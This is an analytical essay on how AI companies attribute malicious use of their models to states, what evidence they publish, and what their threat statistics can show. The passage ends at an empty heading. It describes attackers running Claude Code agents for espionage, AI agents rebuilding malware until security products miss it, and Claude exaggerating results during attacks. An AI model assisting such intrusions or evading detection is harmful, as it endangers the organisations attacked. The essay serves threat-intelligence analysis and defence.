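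Investigators often link activity to a state because it involves the servers, malware or staff of a group that somebody else has already tied to that state. Any mistake in the older attribution then carries over to the new one. In the Central African case, Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group, and added that Russia's foreign intelligence service had apparently taken control of Politology in late 2023. The connection to the intelligence service depends on both claims. If each independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be 81%.

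Attackers sometimes plant evidence that implicates another group. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged detail pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky spotted the forgery, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A user could try the same trick by naming a rival ministry in a conversation with a chatbot. There was little point in doing so when nobody expected the developer to investigate, but it could be worthwhile now that developers publish what they find. Months of drafts, budgets and staff assessments that all fit together deserve more weight than a single name because they would be much harder to fake.

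Contractors complicate attribution more often than forgers do. A state may hire a company that hires freelancers, and companies also build products before they have a buyer. In an AI developer's records, a sales pitch can look much like a commissioned job, because both may contain a ministry's template, its vocabulary and a list of people it dislikes. Payment records or messages with the client would show which it was, but these are usually in bank and email accounts that the AI developer cannot see.

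### Adding up the clues

Analysts can combine clues by using odds. They start with the odds, based on experience, that a state directs an operation of this type, which might be 1 to 4. They then multiply those odds by each clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they would be to find the clue if a state directed the operation than if no state did.

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds of state direction | Probability |
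|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The targets match a ministry's priorities | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The users keep office hours in the capital | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The reports use the ministry's template | 5 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. Suppose the analysts then discover that the users had a copy of the ministry's invitation to bid for a surveillance contract, which included both the template and the list of priorities. Anyone who had one would have the other, so once the analysts have counted the template, the matching targets add no further evidence. If they count only the template and the office hours, the odds fall to 1.875 to 1, a probability of about 65%. They should probably lower the template's ratio too, since a company hoping to win the contract would also use it.

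The starting odds matter as much as the clues. Three independent clues with the same ratios would give a probability of 97% if the analysts started at even odds, but 61% if they started at 1 to 19. Two people who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore reach different answers. A company's past cases are an uncertain guide to the starting odds, because its investigators found many of them by searching where they expected states to be active.

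These numbers are rough judgements, but to choose them analysts have to decide what they are comparing. "No state directed it" could mean that a criminal was responsible, or a contractor without a client. The ministry's template is good evidence against a criminal but does little to rule out a contractor.

### Why skill no longer points to a state

Skill used to be strong evidence of a state operation, because few groups apart from governments could afford a team to write custom malware, find unknown flaws and run dozens of intrusions at once. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60% of state operations once showed this level of skill but only 10% of other operations did, a likelihood ratio of 6. If AI raises those figures to 80% and 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.3, which makes skill slightly weaker evidence than activity during the capital's office hours.

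Working alone, the French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records to expose people associated with a political movement. Anthropic thinks that even a year earlier a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators. It concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google.

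Anthropic departs from its own advice elsewhere in the same report, where it credits a Chinese user who was researching American microwave weapons with "state-grade tradecraft" because the research was so broad and sophisticated. But Claude helped the user compile the research, including a 23-page report for leaders, so its quality is poor evidence of who employed them. The user also claimed to lead a team of three writing defence intelligence and was drafting briefings for senior party, military or security officials, which is better evidence.

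In Anthropic's view, states now differ from criminals mainly in intent. Investigators have to infer intent from what the attackers take and what they do with it. One of the ShinyHunters suspects ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, which leaves little doubt about the motive. Stolen diplomatic mail suggests a government customer, but a criminal may have taken it hoping to find one.

### Probability and confidence

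Analysts who have arrived at a probability of 65% or 88% must still convey it to their readers. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The directive gives two sets of terms for probability and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
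|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the invented example, the analysts rated state direction "very likely" when they treated the clues as independent, but lowered the rating to "likely" after they found the tender.

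Confidence in a probability estimate depends on the reasoning behind it, the amount and quality of the evidence, and how well the analyst understands the subject. One analyst could arrive at 65% after reading months of conversations and payment records, and another could arrive at the same figure after reading one evening's chat. The second analyst should have less confidence in it, because a single new document could change it a great deal.

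The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, compared how agencies set confidence levels. All gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. Senior officials had found it confusing when assessments put probability and confidence in the same sentence, which the directive forbids. A reader told that analysts have "low confidence that an attack is likely", for example, may conclude that an attack is unlikely, when the analysts only meant that their evidence was weak.

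ODNI also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other plausible explanations and acknowledge significant evidence against their view. AI companies do not have to follow these rules, but the rules are a good test of the companies' wording.

### Seven cases from Anthropic's report

The following seven cases from September 2026 differ in how far the attribution went. The confidence levels are Anthropic's own, and it gave none for four of the cases.

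| Case | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-84002, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High |
| GTG-20006, espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Hackers tied to the Russian state | Not given |
| GTG-14010, recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| GTG-14022, briefings on dissidents | A contractor with Chinese government clients | Medium |
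| GTG-17001, anti-torpedo system | Someone associated with an unnamed Chinese arms manufacturer | Not given |
| GTG-27005, drone swarm | A small team of Russian freelancers | Not given |
| GTG-10007, hacking from Changsha | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | Not given |

The Emirati case involves attribution to a state. Besides the instructions that named officials as recipients, Anthropic found that the user had paid for the social media network that spread the material. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". This shows a well-funded secret campaign, but a lobbying firm that wanted to impress the officials could have left the same evidence. Anthropic presumably based its high confidence on further evidence that it did not describe. Its text links the operation to government officials, while its heading calls the operation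 "UAE-directed". The heading's claim needs more evidence, because officials sometimes act for a faction or for themselves.

Anthropic wrote that its attribution of GTG-20006 was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not rule out the link. Evidence that a hacker speaks Russian, for example, would be consistent with Midnight Blizzard, but also with Russian military intelligence or an ordinary criminal gang.

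Anthropic's evidence was stronger than its wording suggested. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected with government or defence, and scanned the email and remote access systems of over two dozen Ukrainian government bodies. The actor also spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. The theft of 300,000 identity records from a North African authority fits this pattern less well, but most of the other activity would have been of little use to a criminal. The evidence makes a Russian state customer very likely. It is much weaker on which Russian agency was responsible, because several would want the same material. Anthropic could have judged the two questions separately and given a probability for each.

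Anthropic had low confidence that the user in the GTG-14010 case was a contractor for Chinese state security "rather than a state security organ acting directly". The state would be responsible either way, so the doubt is only about whether it used an intermediary. A reader who noticed only the word "low" would probably dismiss the whole case. Anthropic called the operation "government-aligned" but did not say how confident it was that the state was involved at all. The user drafted bids and brochures for government buyers, which suggests a contractor. The user also picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang, and no one could put pressure on those relatives without the help of China's domestic security services.

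Anthropic handled GTG-14022 better, because it showed how its certainty fell with each further claim. It had high confidence that two groups of accounts, which shared infrastructure, belonged to the same actor, and medium confidence that this actor was a contractor working for the government. It judged that the clients were "likely" connected to state security or to the party's propaganda and influence bodies. The evidence of an official client was good, since the user turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings, some of which recommended measures that only a state could carry out. But Anthropic gave no explicit reason for thinking the actor was a contractor rather than a government office, so outsiders cannot judge whether "medium" is right.

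Anthropic concluded that the drone developers in GTG-27005 were "not a Russian state entity". Eight of their nine accounts were for ordinary freelance work. The developers also had ties to a regional university, and said that the defence ministry and two other Russian bodies had funded them. Anthropic could not verify the funding claim. If it is true, the team was private but state-sponsored, which Anthropic's conclusion does not rule out.

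In the GTG-17001 case, Anthropic said it could not attribute the work to "a specific entity or actor". The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, yet had Claude write a Chinese proposal of more than 200 pages for a system that Anthropic believed was meant for the Chinese navy. The documents reveal the purpose and the probable customer, but many companies could have written them. Anthropic was right not to guess, since a guess could have led to sanctions on the wrong manufacturer.

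The Changsha case has a lot of detail about the people behind the accounts and almost none linking them to an organisation or a state. Anthropic learned that two of the operators were studying computing at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was applying to another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking. The group scouted the networks of foreign governments, and its 13 automated agents collected military publications and other public material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But its members concentrated their hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation.

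The students might have been working for the state or for a private contractor, or building a portfolio to show employers. Anthropic prudently named no sponsor, but it called the activity "a sustained espionage operation". Most readers will take that to mean a government ordered it.

### How OpenAI and Google word their judgements

OpenAI often starts by attributing accounts to a place. In February 2026 it wrote that a scam "very likely originated in Cambodia" and that the accounts using the Hong Kong consultancy's name "likely originated in China". This wording is good because it includes a probability and doesn't claim to know who employed the users. OpenAI was vaguer about its largest case, saying it had banned an account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which could describe a police officer, a contractor or an informant. The user had ChatGPT edit status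 reports on operations with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so the user was probably close to the work. OpenAI also found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports, but most of its information about the scale of the operations came from the user.

Headlines can add certainty that the text does not support. In June 2026 OpenAI used the phrase "PRC-linked influence operations" in a title, but the text described accounts "likely originating from China" and "apparent" covert operations. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China, which can mean the country or its government. Someone who reads only the title may think OpenAI judged that the government was behind the operations, when its judgement was about where the users were.

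Google's names for threat actors reflect how far its analysts have got in identifying them. The analysts use "UNC" (for "uncategorised") and a number for a cluster of activity that they have not yet assigned to a known group, and "APT" for some established groups. In May 2026 Google wrote that UNC5673 had "notable overlaps" with a group called TEMP.Hex, but it kept them separate. If it finds better evidence that they are the same group, it can merge them without retracting anything.

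Google is less precise about governments. It calls UNC5673 a "PRC-nexus" cluster, and "nexus" could cover anyone from an intelligence officer to a freelancer. When it writes "suspected PRC-nexus", it doesn't say how much doubt it has, or whether the doubt is about the country or the government. In its report on late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the firmer term "government-backed" for actors from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. An official comparing the three companies' reports on one operation might find "likely originating from China" in the first, "PRC-nexus" in the second and "government-aligned" in the third. None of the companies would have said that Beijing ordered the operation, but the official could easily count the reports as three findings that it did.

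## Deciding what evidence to publish

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the hacking phase by phase, but it does not explain why Anthropic blamed China or help readers find out whether the same hackers had been in their own networks. Security researchers, a rival company's chief scientist and members of Congress soon argued about the report, often over different issues.

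### What Anthropic claimed and what it left out

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It built software that directed many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. The company confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

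In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report stated the attribution as fact, with no confidence level.

The post also first said, wrongly, that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a dated note admitting the mistake, which may have inflated the speed about a thousandfold. Anthropic had offered the speed as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Even at the lower speed, a person could not have typed each request, but a simple script can send several requests a second, so speed alone cannot show how much Claude decided for itself.

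Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and named no victims. It gave no reason for thinking that the group was Chinese or worked for a state.

### The case against China

Arnaud Bertrand, a commentator on X, gave the report to Claude and asked whether it contained any proof of Chinese state involvement. Claude found "no evidence whatsoever", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. A chatbot's opinion is not conclusive, but anyone can confirm this finding by reading the report.

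Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, soon gave a reporter some of the company's reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and that its targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

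A month later Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a similar list in testimony (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He added that the operators took lunch breaks that matched the Chinese workday, and that the network they used to hide their access to Claude had provided technical evidence.

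Some of these clues are much better than others. Office hours, as in OpenAI's Hong Kong consultancy case, would also fit other countries in the same time zone. A Chinese holiday would rule out more countries, but neither man said which holiday it was. Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days from mid-September, before China's long autumn holiday starts on 1 October. Earlier activity by the same operators may explain this, but readers cannot check the clue without a date. A private Chinese company would also keep these hours and holidays. The overlap with earlier state-sponsored actors is the best evidence on the two lists of a state's involvement, but Klein did not say which actors he meant or what had overlapped.

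Anthropic was willing to give its list of evidence to a reporter and then to Congress, so it could have put the same list in its report. A single paragraph would have let critics argue about how good the evidence was instead of whether there was any.

Anthropic could also have discussed in its report why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was watching for them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham told Congress that American limits on chip exports had held back Chinese AI, so the hackers had to use a better American model. A third possibility is that the hackers did not work for the state.

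Two weeks after publication, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify. In its letter, the committee cited the report and attributed the operation to a "PRC state-sponsored group", without giving a confidence level. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, whose entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* more carefully calls the group "a likely China nexus espionage actor".

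### What defenders could use

Defenders also complained that without indicators, they could not tell whether they too had been victims. This complaint would have stood even if Anthropic had proved that China was responsible. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained the problem for general readers in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). By contrast, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

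Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, but it could find them only through its own investigation. If the group had also attacked organisations without using Claude, those victims needed public indicators even more.

In a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the "complete lack of IoCs" (indicators of compromise) suggested that Anthropic did not want to be "called out". He also thought that defenders' existing software would probably catch the open-source tools the group had used. If he was right about the tools, defenders lost little by not having the indicators, and the omission mainly hurt people who wanted to check Anthropic's account.

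An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn said that a threat report normally contains domains, file fingerprints, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, and recommendations. The Stack, which quoted the list, noted that Anthropic had named none of the open-source tools. These are public programs that legitimate security testers use every day, so it is hard to see what Anthropic protected by leaving out their names.

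Beaumont went too far when he wrote on LinkedIn that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. MITRE matched Anthropic's account to about two dozen entries in its catalogue, including network scanning and the creation of hidden accounts. A security team can check whether its monitoring would detect each of these. That helps the team prepare for similar attacks, but it doesn't show whether GTG-1002 has already broken in.

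### How much Claude did on its own

Other critics doubted that Claude could have done what Anthropic described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". The article also compared AI to older hacking tools that had been useful without making attacks much worse, and raised the question of what the automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded.

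Tentler's disbelief now looks mistaken, because within ten months Anthropic was finding criminals and lone activists who worked in much the same way. The success rate is also a weaker objection than it looks. Only four of the 30 attempted break-ins succeeded, about 13%, but Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Jason Healey, a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argued that AI lets a state's weaker teams attack more targets cheaply and frees its best hackers for the hardest ones.

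Anthropic was inconsistent about what the 80 to 90% figure measured. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that the figure was a share of "tactical operations" in the report but a share of the whole campaign in the post. In his oral testimony, Graham called it a share of the work "that previously required humans to do".

The choice matters because Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Measured by time, Claude did about 96% of that job. But Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. If Anthropic had included that work, Claude's share would have been lower, though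 outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic had reported some failures in general terms, saying that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its results.

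Some experts accepted part of the account. James Corera, who directs ASPI's cyber programme, wrote in The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025) that the case showed how attackers could deprive defenders of the time they need to notice and respond. Organisations install security updates and review their systems on schedules designed for human opponents, while an AI agent can rebuild an attack in minutes. His argument would hold even if Claude had done only 60% of the work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, told Live Science that the attacks looked basic but the group's coordination of them was new, which is probably the fairest reading of what Anthropic published.

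### Marketing and lobbying

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had commented on the case, that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit one's own company. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff".

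The marketing charge has some merit. Semafor reported that a company can seem more transparent by disclosing its own bad news, though vague disclosures may provoke a backlash. Anthropic's report also demonstrated how capable Claude was.

LeCun's more specific accusation fits the report less well. In it, Anthropic urged security teams to use AI and developers to improve their safeguards, but did not call for limits on open-source models. LeCun also had an interest of his own, because Meta gave away its Llama models.

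But Anthropic did use the case to lobby. Graham asked Congress to put government testing of AI models into law and to set up better channels for sharing threat intelligence, and he warned against relaxing controls on chip exports to China. He argued that those controls had kept China from training a model as good as the American ones, so the hackers had used an American model, which had allowed Anthropic to catch them.

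If an ordinary criminal gang had run the same campaign, it would have revealed just as much about Claude's abilities but would have been a much weaker argument for chip controls. Anthropic's policy argument therefore relied most on the Chinese state's involvement, for which the report contained no evidence. The attribution may still be right, but a company that stands to gain from an accusation should expect readers to discount it, and should therefore publish more of its evidence.

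### The standard Mandiant set in 2013

Security professionals often judge such reports against *APT1* (2013), in which Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations since 2006.

Mandiant released more than 3,000 indicators with the report, including domains, file fingerprints and 13 encryption certificates, and described over 40 families of malware. It also showed how it had reached its conclusion. Over two years it had recorded the intruders logging in to their own attack servers 1,905 times, and in 97% of those sessions their keyboards were set to simplified Chinese. It traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served the district where the unit had its headquarters. It included a table comparing what it had seen of the hackers with what was publicly known about the unit's mission, size, staff and location.

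Mandiant also described the only alternative it could think of, which was that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers was running a huge espionage campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". This showed readers what they would have to believe if they rejected the attribution. Mandiant added that it had used no classified information, and acknowledged that in 2010 it had seen no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved.

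The report had faults. Other explanations were possible, such as a contractor working for the unit. Mandiant also published the probable name and birth year of one hacker while admitting that several people online matched both, which was unfair to the innocent ones. But its main conclusion held up well. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, including one they identified as "UglyGorilla", a hacker Mandiant had profiled.

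Mandiant wanted publicity too. Selby wrote in the security magazine CSO that it was no coincidence the report came out just before the industry's biggest conference. Readers could overlook the timing because Mandiant had given them evidence they could check.

Anthropic had two months and one company's records, while Mandiant had seven years and nearly 150 victims, so it would be unfair to expect as much from Anthropic. An October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity is a fairer comparison. Volexity judged with "a high degree of confidence", as quoted by The Stack, that a group it called UTA0388 was using AI models. It warned that no single piece of evidence could prove this, but said it was persuaded by the combination of nonsensical decisions, the pace of the campaign and the wide variety of attacks. It also published indicators. Anthropic had direct access to GTG-1002's conversations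 with Claude but explained less about how it had identified the group.

Outsiders can look up a domain or examine malware themselves, but only the AI developer has the conversations. Readers of its reports therefore depend more on the developer's explanation of its reasoning than Mandiant's readers did.

### Reasons to hold evidence back

Publishing evidence can teach the actor to hide. Mandiant had been watching the hacking group APT1 at work and expected it to change its methods after reading the firm's report. Dan McWhorter, who ran threat intelligence at Mandiant, called the decision to publish "painstaking" because the firm risked losing much of its ability to follow the group (McWhorter, 2013, *Mandiant Exposes APT1*). Mandiant published anyway, hoping at least to make the group's work harder for a while.

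Publishing carried less of this risk for Anthropic. It had already banned GTG-1002's accounts, so the group knew in September that Anthropic had found it. If Anthropic had published a list of the group's servers in November, the group would have learned little beyond which ones Anthropic had noticed.

If Anthropic connected the accounts through a payment pattern or a repeated phrase in the prompts, publishing that detail would teach the group, and every other actor who read the report, to avoid it. Publishing the prompts, as Easterly requested, carries a similar risk, because a prompt that got Claude to cooperate might work for someone else. A developer can reasonably publish what it knows about the attacker's servers and malware, which the attacker already knows, and withhold how it detects and links accounts.

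Deciding which evidence for attribution to publish is harder. If hackers learn that their lunch breaks helped identify them, they can change their hours. But Anthropic could not use this risk to defend its silence in November, because it disclosed the working hours within days. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a company can at least name the type, such as "payment records" or "information from a partner", and say that it is withholding the details.

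The timing of publication can matter as much as the content. Anthropic had signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams. If those teams were still inside the victims' networks, publishing the indicators too early might have alerted them to secure their access or hide evidence of their activity. That risk would justify a delay while the known victims removed the intruders, but not withholding the indicators permanently, because other victims might need them to find the same intruders.

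Victims have their own reasons for wanting secrecy, since a break-in can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. If they expect an AI company to name them, they may refuse to confirm what happened. But a company can describe victims without naming them. Mandiant gave the victims' industries, the share with headquarters in English-speaking countries, and the average time the hackers had stayed inside, which was 356 days. Anthropic listed four kinds of organisation in "multiple countries" and was vague about the number of break-ins.

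Even specialists then got the facts wrong. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said they targeted about 30 and got into a few. Lee wrote of "approximately 30 US targets" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, although Graham's written testimony mentioned foreign governments and global companies. Publishing an exact count of break-ins and a list of regions might have prevented both mistakes without exposing anyone.

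Anthropic's main reply to the complaint about indicators was that it had shared them privately. Klein said that technology firms, research laboratories and others with information-sharing agreements had received them, and Graham told Congress that other frontier developers were among the recipients. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, told Congress that the forum runs a private channel for threat intelligence.

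Private sharing protects the organisations that receive the indicators, and may protect the customers of any security firm among them. It does less for a small ministry or chemical manufacturer that has no sharing agreement and does not know whom to ask. It also leaves the public with only Anthropic's word. One of the recipients could have publicly confirmed that the indicators matched real attacks without revealing anything useful to the hackers.

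### What had changed by September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report gave defenders much more usable detail. For GTG-20006, the espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia, it included a section of indicators and named the malware the group used against Windows, Android and Apple devices. It also referred readers to Microsoft's July report on one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi, so they had a second source to compare. For the suspected ShinyHunters criminals, it published an operator's aliases and the web address of his shop for stolen payment cards.

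The GTG-20006 case also shows why such lists may become less useful. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. A published file fingerprint could be out of date within hours. Defenders can still use it to search old records for a past break-in, but a description of the group's behaviour is likely to be useful for longer in catching the next attack. Investigators also lose less by publishing the fingerprint, because the malware was going to change anyway.

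Anthropic's explanations of who was responsible improved less. Anthropic spent many paragraphs on how GTG-20006 worked but only two sentences on attribution, so readers had to work out from the list of targets why a Russian state customer was likely.

Anthropic also mentioned the November 2025 campaign again, this time as the work of a "suspected state-sponsored" actor. The word "suspected" may not be significant, or Anthropic may have become less sure of its attribution. When it misstated the speed of Claude's requests, it corrected the error within a day and added a note explaining exactly what was wrong. A change in its view of a government's responsibility would deserve a correction at least as prompt and specific.

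### A checklist for publishing an attribution

1. Say who was responsible and how sure you are, and use the same words in the report, the summary and the headline. Anthropic put its confidence level only in the shorter post.

2. List the evidence for the attribution and say which items count most. Anthropic's readers had to get the list from a news article and a congressional hearing. If some evidence must stay secret, name its type.

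3. Include the details that would let someone test a clue. Nobody can check an unnamed holiday.

4. Discuss the best alternative explanation, as Mandiant tried to do. Anthropic left others to guess why Chinese spies would choose Claude.

5. Publish the indicators once the known victims have had time to act on them. If you can share them only privately, tell other organisations how to ask for them. Murray's defenders could not find out whether GTG-1002 had attacked them.

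6. Describe the victims without naming them, and give separate numbers for organisations targeted and organisations breached. Journalists and experts confused the two, and also got the countries wrong.

7. Define every important number. Anthropic gave the 80 to 90% three different meanings and left out the work of building the software.

8. Have the investigators check the summary before it goes out, and date every correction. This applies to attributions as well as to figures such as the speed of requests.

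9. Leave out the name of a suspected individual unless the evidence points to one person. Mandiant published a name and birth year that several people shared.

10. Say what your company is asking governments to do about the threat. Graham's argument for chip controls came a month after the report, when LeCun had already accused Anthropic of wanting something else.

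## What the numbers in threat reports can and cannot show

Anthropic later gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100. The score comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which three of the company's employees analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The American telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its yearly report on data breaches, so many people will see the percentages without learning how Anthropic chose the accounts.

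### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It included only those it knew enough about to classify, leaving out others it had banned for cyber misuse in the same period. It summarized what each user had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE's catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

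It then scored each account from 0 to 100 with a formula called ARiES (AI Risk Enablement Score), which adds up three parts.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, skill, attempts to avoid detection, links to known threats |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the interface used |
| Impact | 0–30 | Classifier scores and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

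Claude itself grades the user's skill based on the prompts and tools. Working through the API or Claude Code adds more points than using the chat window, because both make it easier to automate an attack.

The most common use of Claude was writing malware, which 560 of the accounts (67.3%) did. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. These 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but stood out because of the software that directed Claude.

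The study also found that users had become more dangerous. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second.

### What a sample of banned accounts leaves out

The two-thirds figure describes users whom Anthropic caught, banned and could document in detail. It does not show that two thirds of all hackers, or even of those who use Claude, use AI to write malware. The sample leaves out hackers who escaped notice, used another company's model or ran one on their own machines, and nobody knows how many there are. It may also include a few innocent users, since detection produces false alarms.

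Choosing well-documented accounts probably affected the results too. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Someone who has Claude write and run programs leaves investigators more activity to classify than someone who asks it a few questions, and is also more likely to be writing malware.

Bans also cut the record short. Hackers usually write their malware before they move through a victim's network, so if Anthropic bans them while they are still writing it, the later stage never appears in the data. The low figure for lateral movement may therefore partly reflect how quickly Anthropic acted.

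The study calls the 832 accounts "actors", but one person can have several accounts. An Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's September 2026 report used free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single operator. In a study like this one, that developer could count as 16 actors.

Some of the findings may result from how the score is calculated. The score depends partly on the harm a user asks for, so users who want help with lateral movement would tend to score higher whatever else they did. Guru and colleagues removed the points for skill to check for this problem, and the ranking hardly changed. A similar check for lateral movement would show how much of the roughly ten-point gap comes from the scoring.

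The rise from 33% to 56% is the most alarming result. The study acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but it could explain all of it. Suppose that a third of malicious users were medium risk or higher throughout the year. If Anthropic became 2.6 times as likely to catch those users, and no better at catching low-risk ones, the medium-or-higher share of the sample would rise from 33% to 56% even though the mix of malicious users had not changed. A more capable model could also raise the scores, because they depend partly on how much the model could help.

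Account discovery (listing the user accounts on a network the hacker has already entered) rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic would see this pattern if the users had become more dangerous, but also if its classifiers had become better at spotting activity inside networks.

The study also claims that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. The percentages cannot show this, because the share of risky users can rise even while the total number of users falls. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, goes further and treats the 832 accounts as evidence of "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks", although Anthropic counted accounts rather than attacks.

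### Counting networks

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024. A network can be a few accounts or an operation with hundreds of staff, and either counts as one. The total can only rise, and it would rise faster if OpenAI hired more investigators or published more of the cases it already had. To tell whether misuse was growing, readers would need to know how much effort OpenAI had put into finding it in each period.

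OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The first use is easier to count, because someone who asks whether a message is a scam has no reason to hide, while a scammer who asks for a friendly text message may look like any other user. The ratio also doesn't show how many people scammers reach, since one scammer can send the same message to thousands.

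### The reach of influence operations

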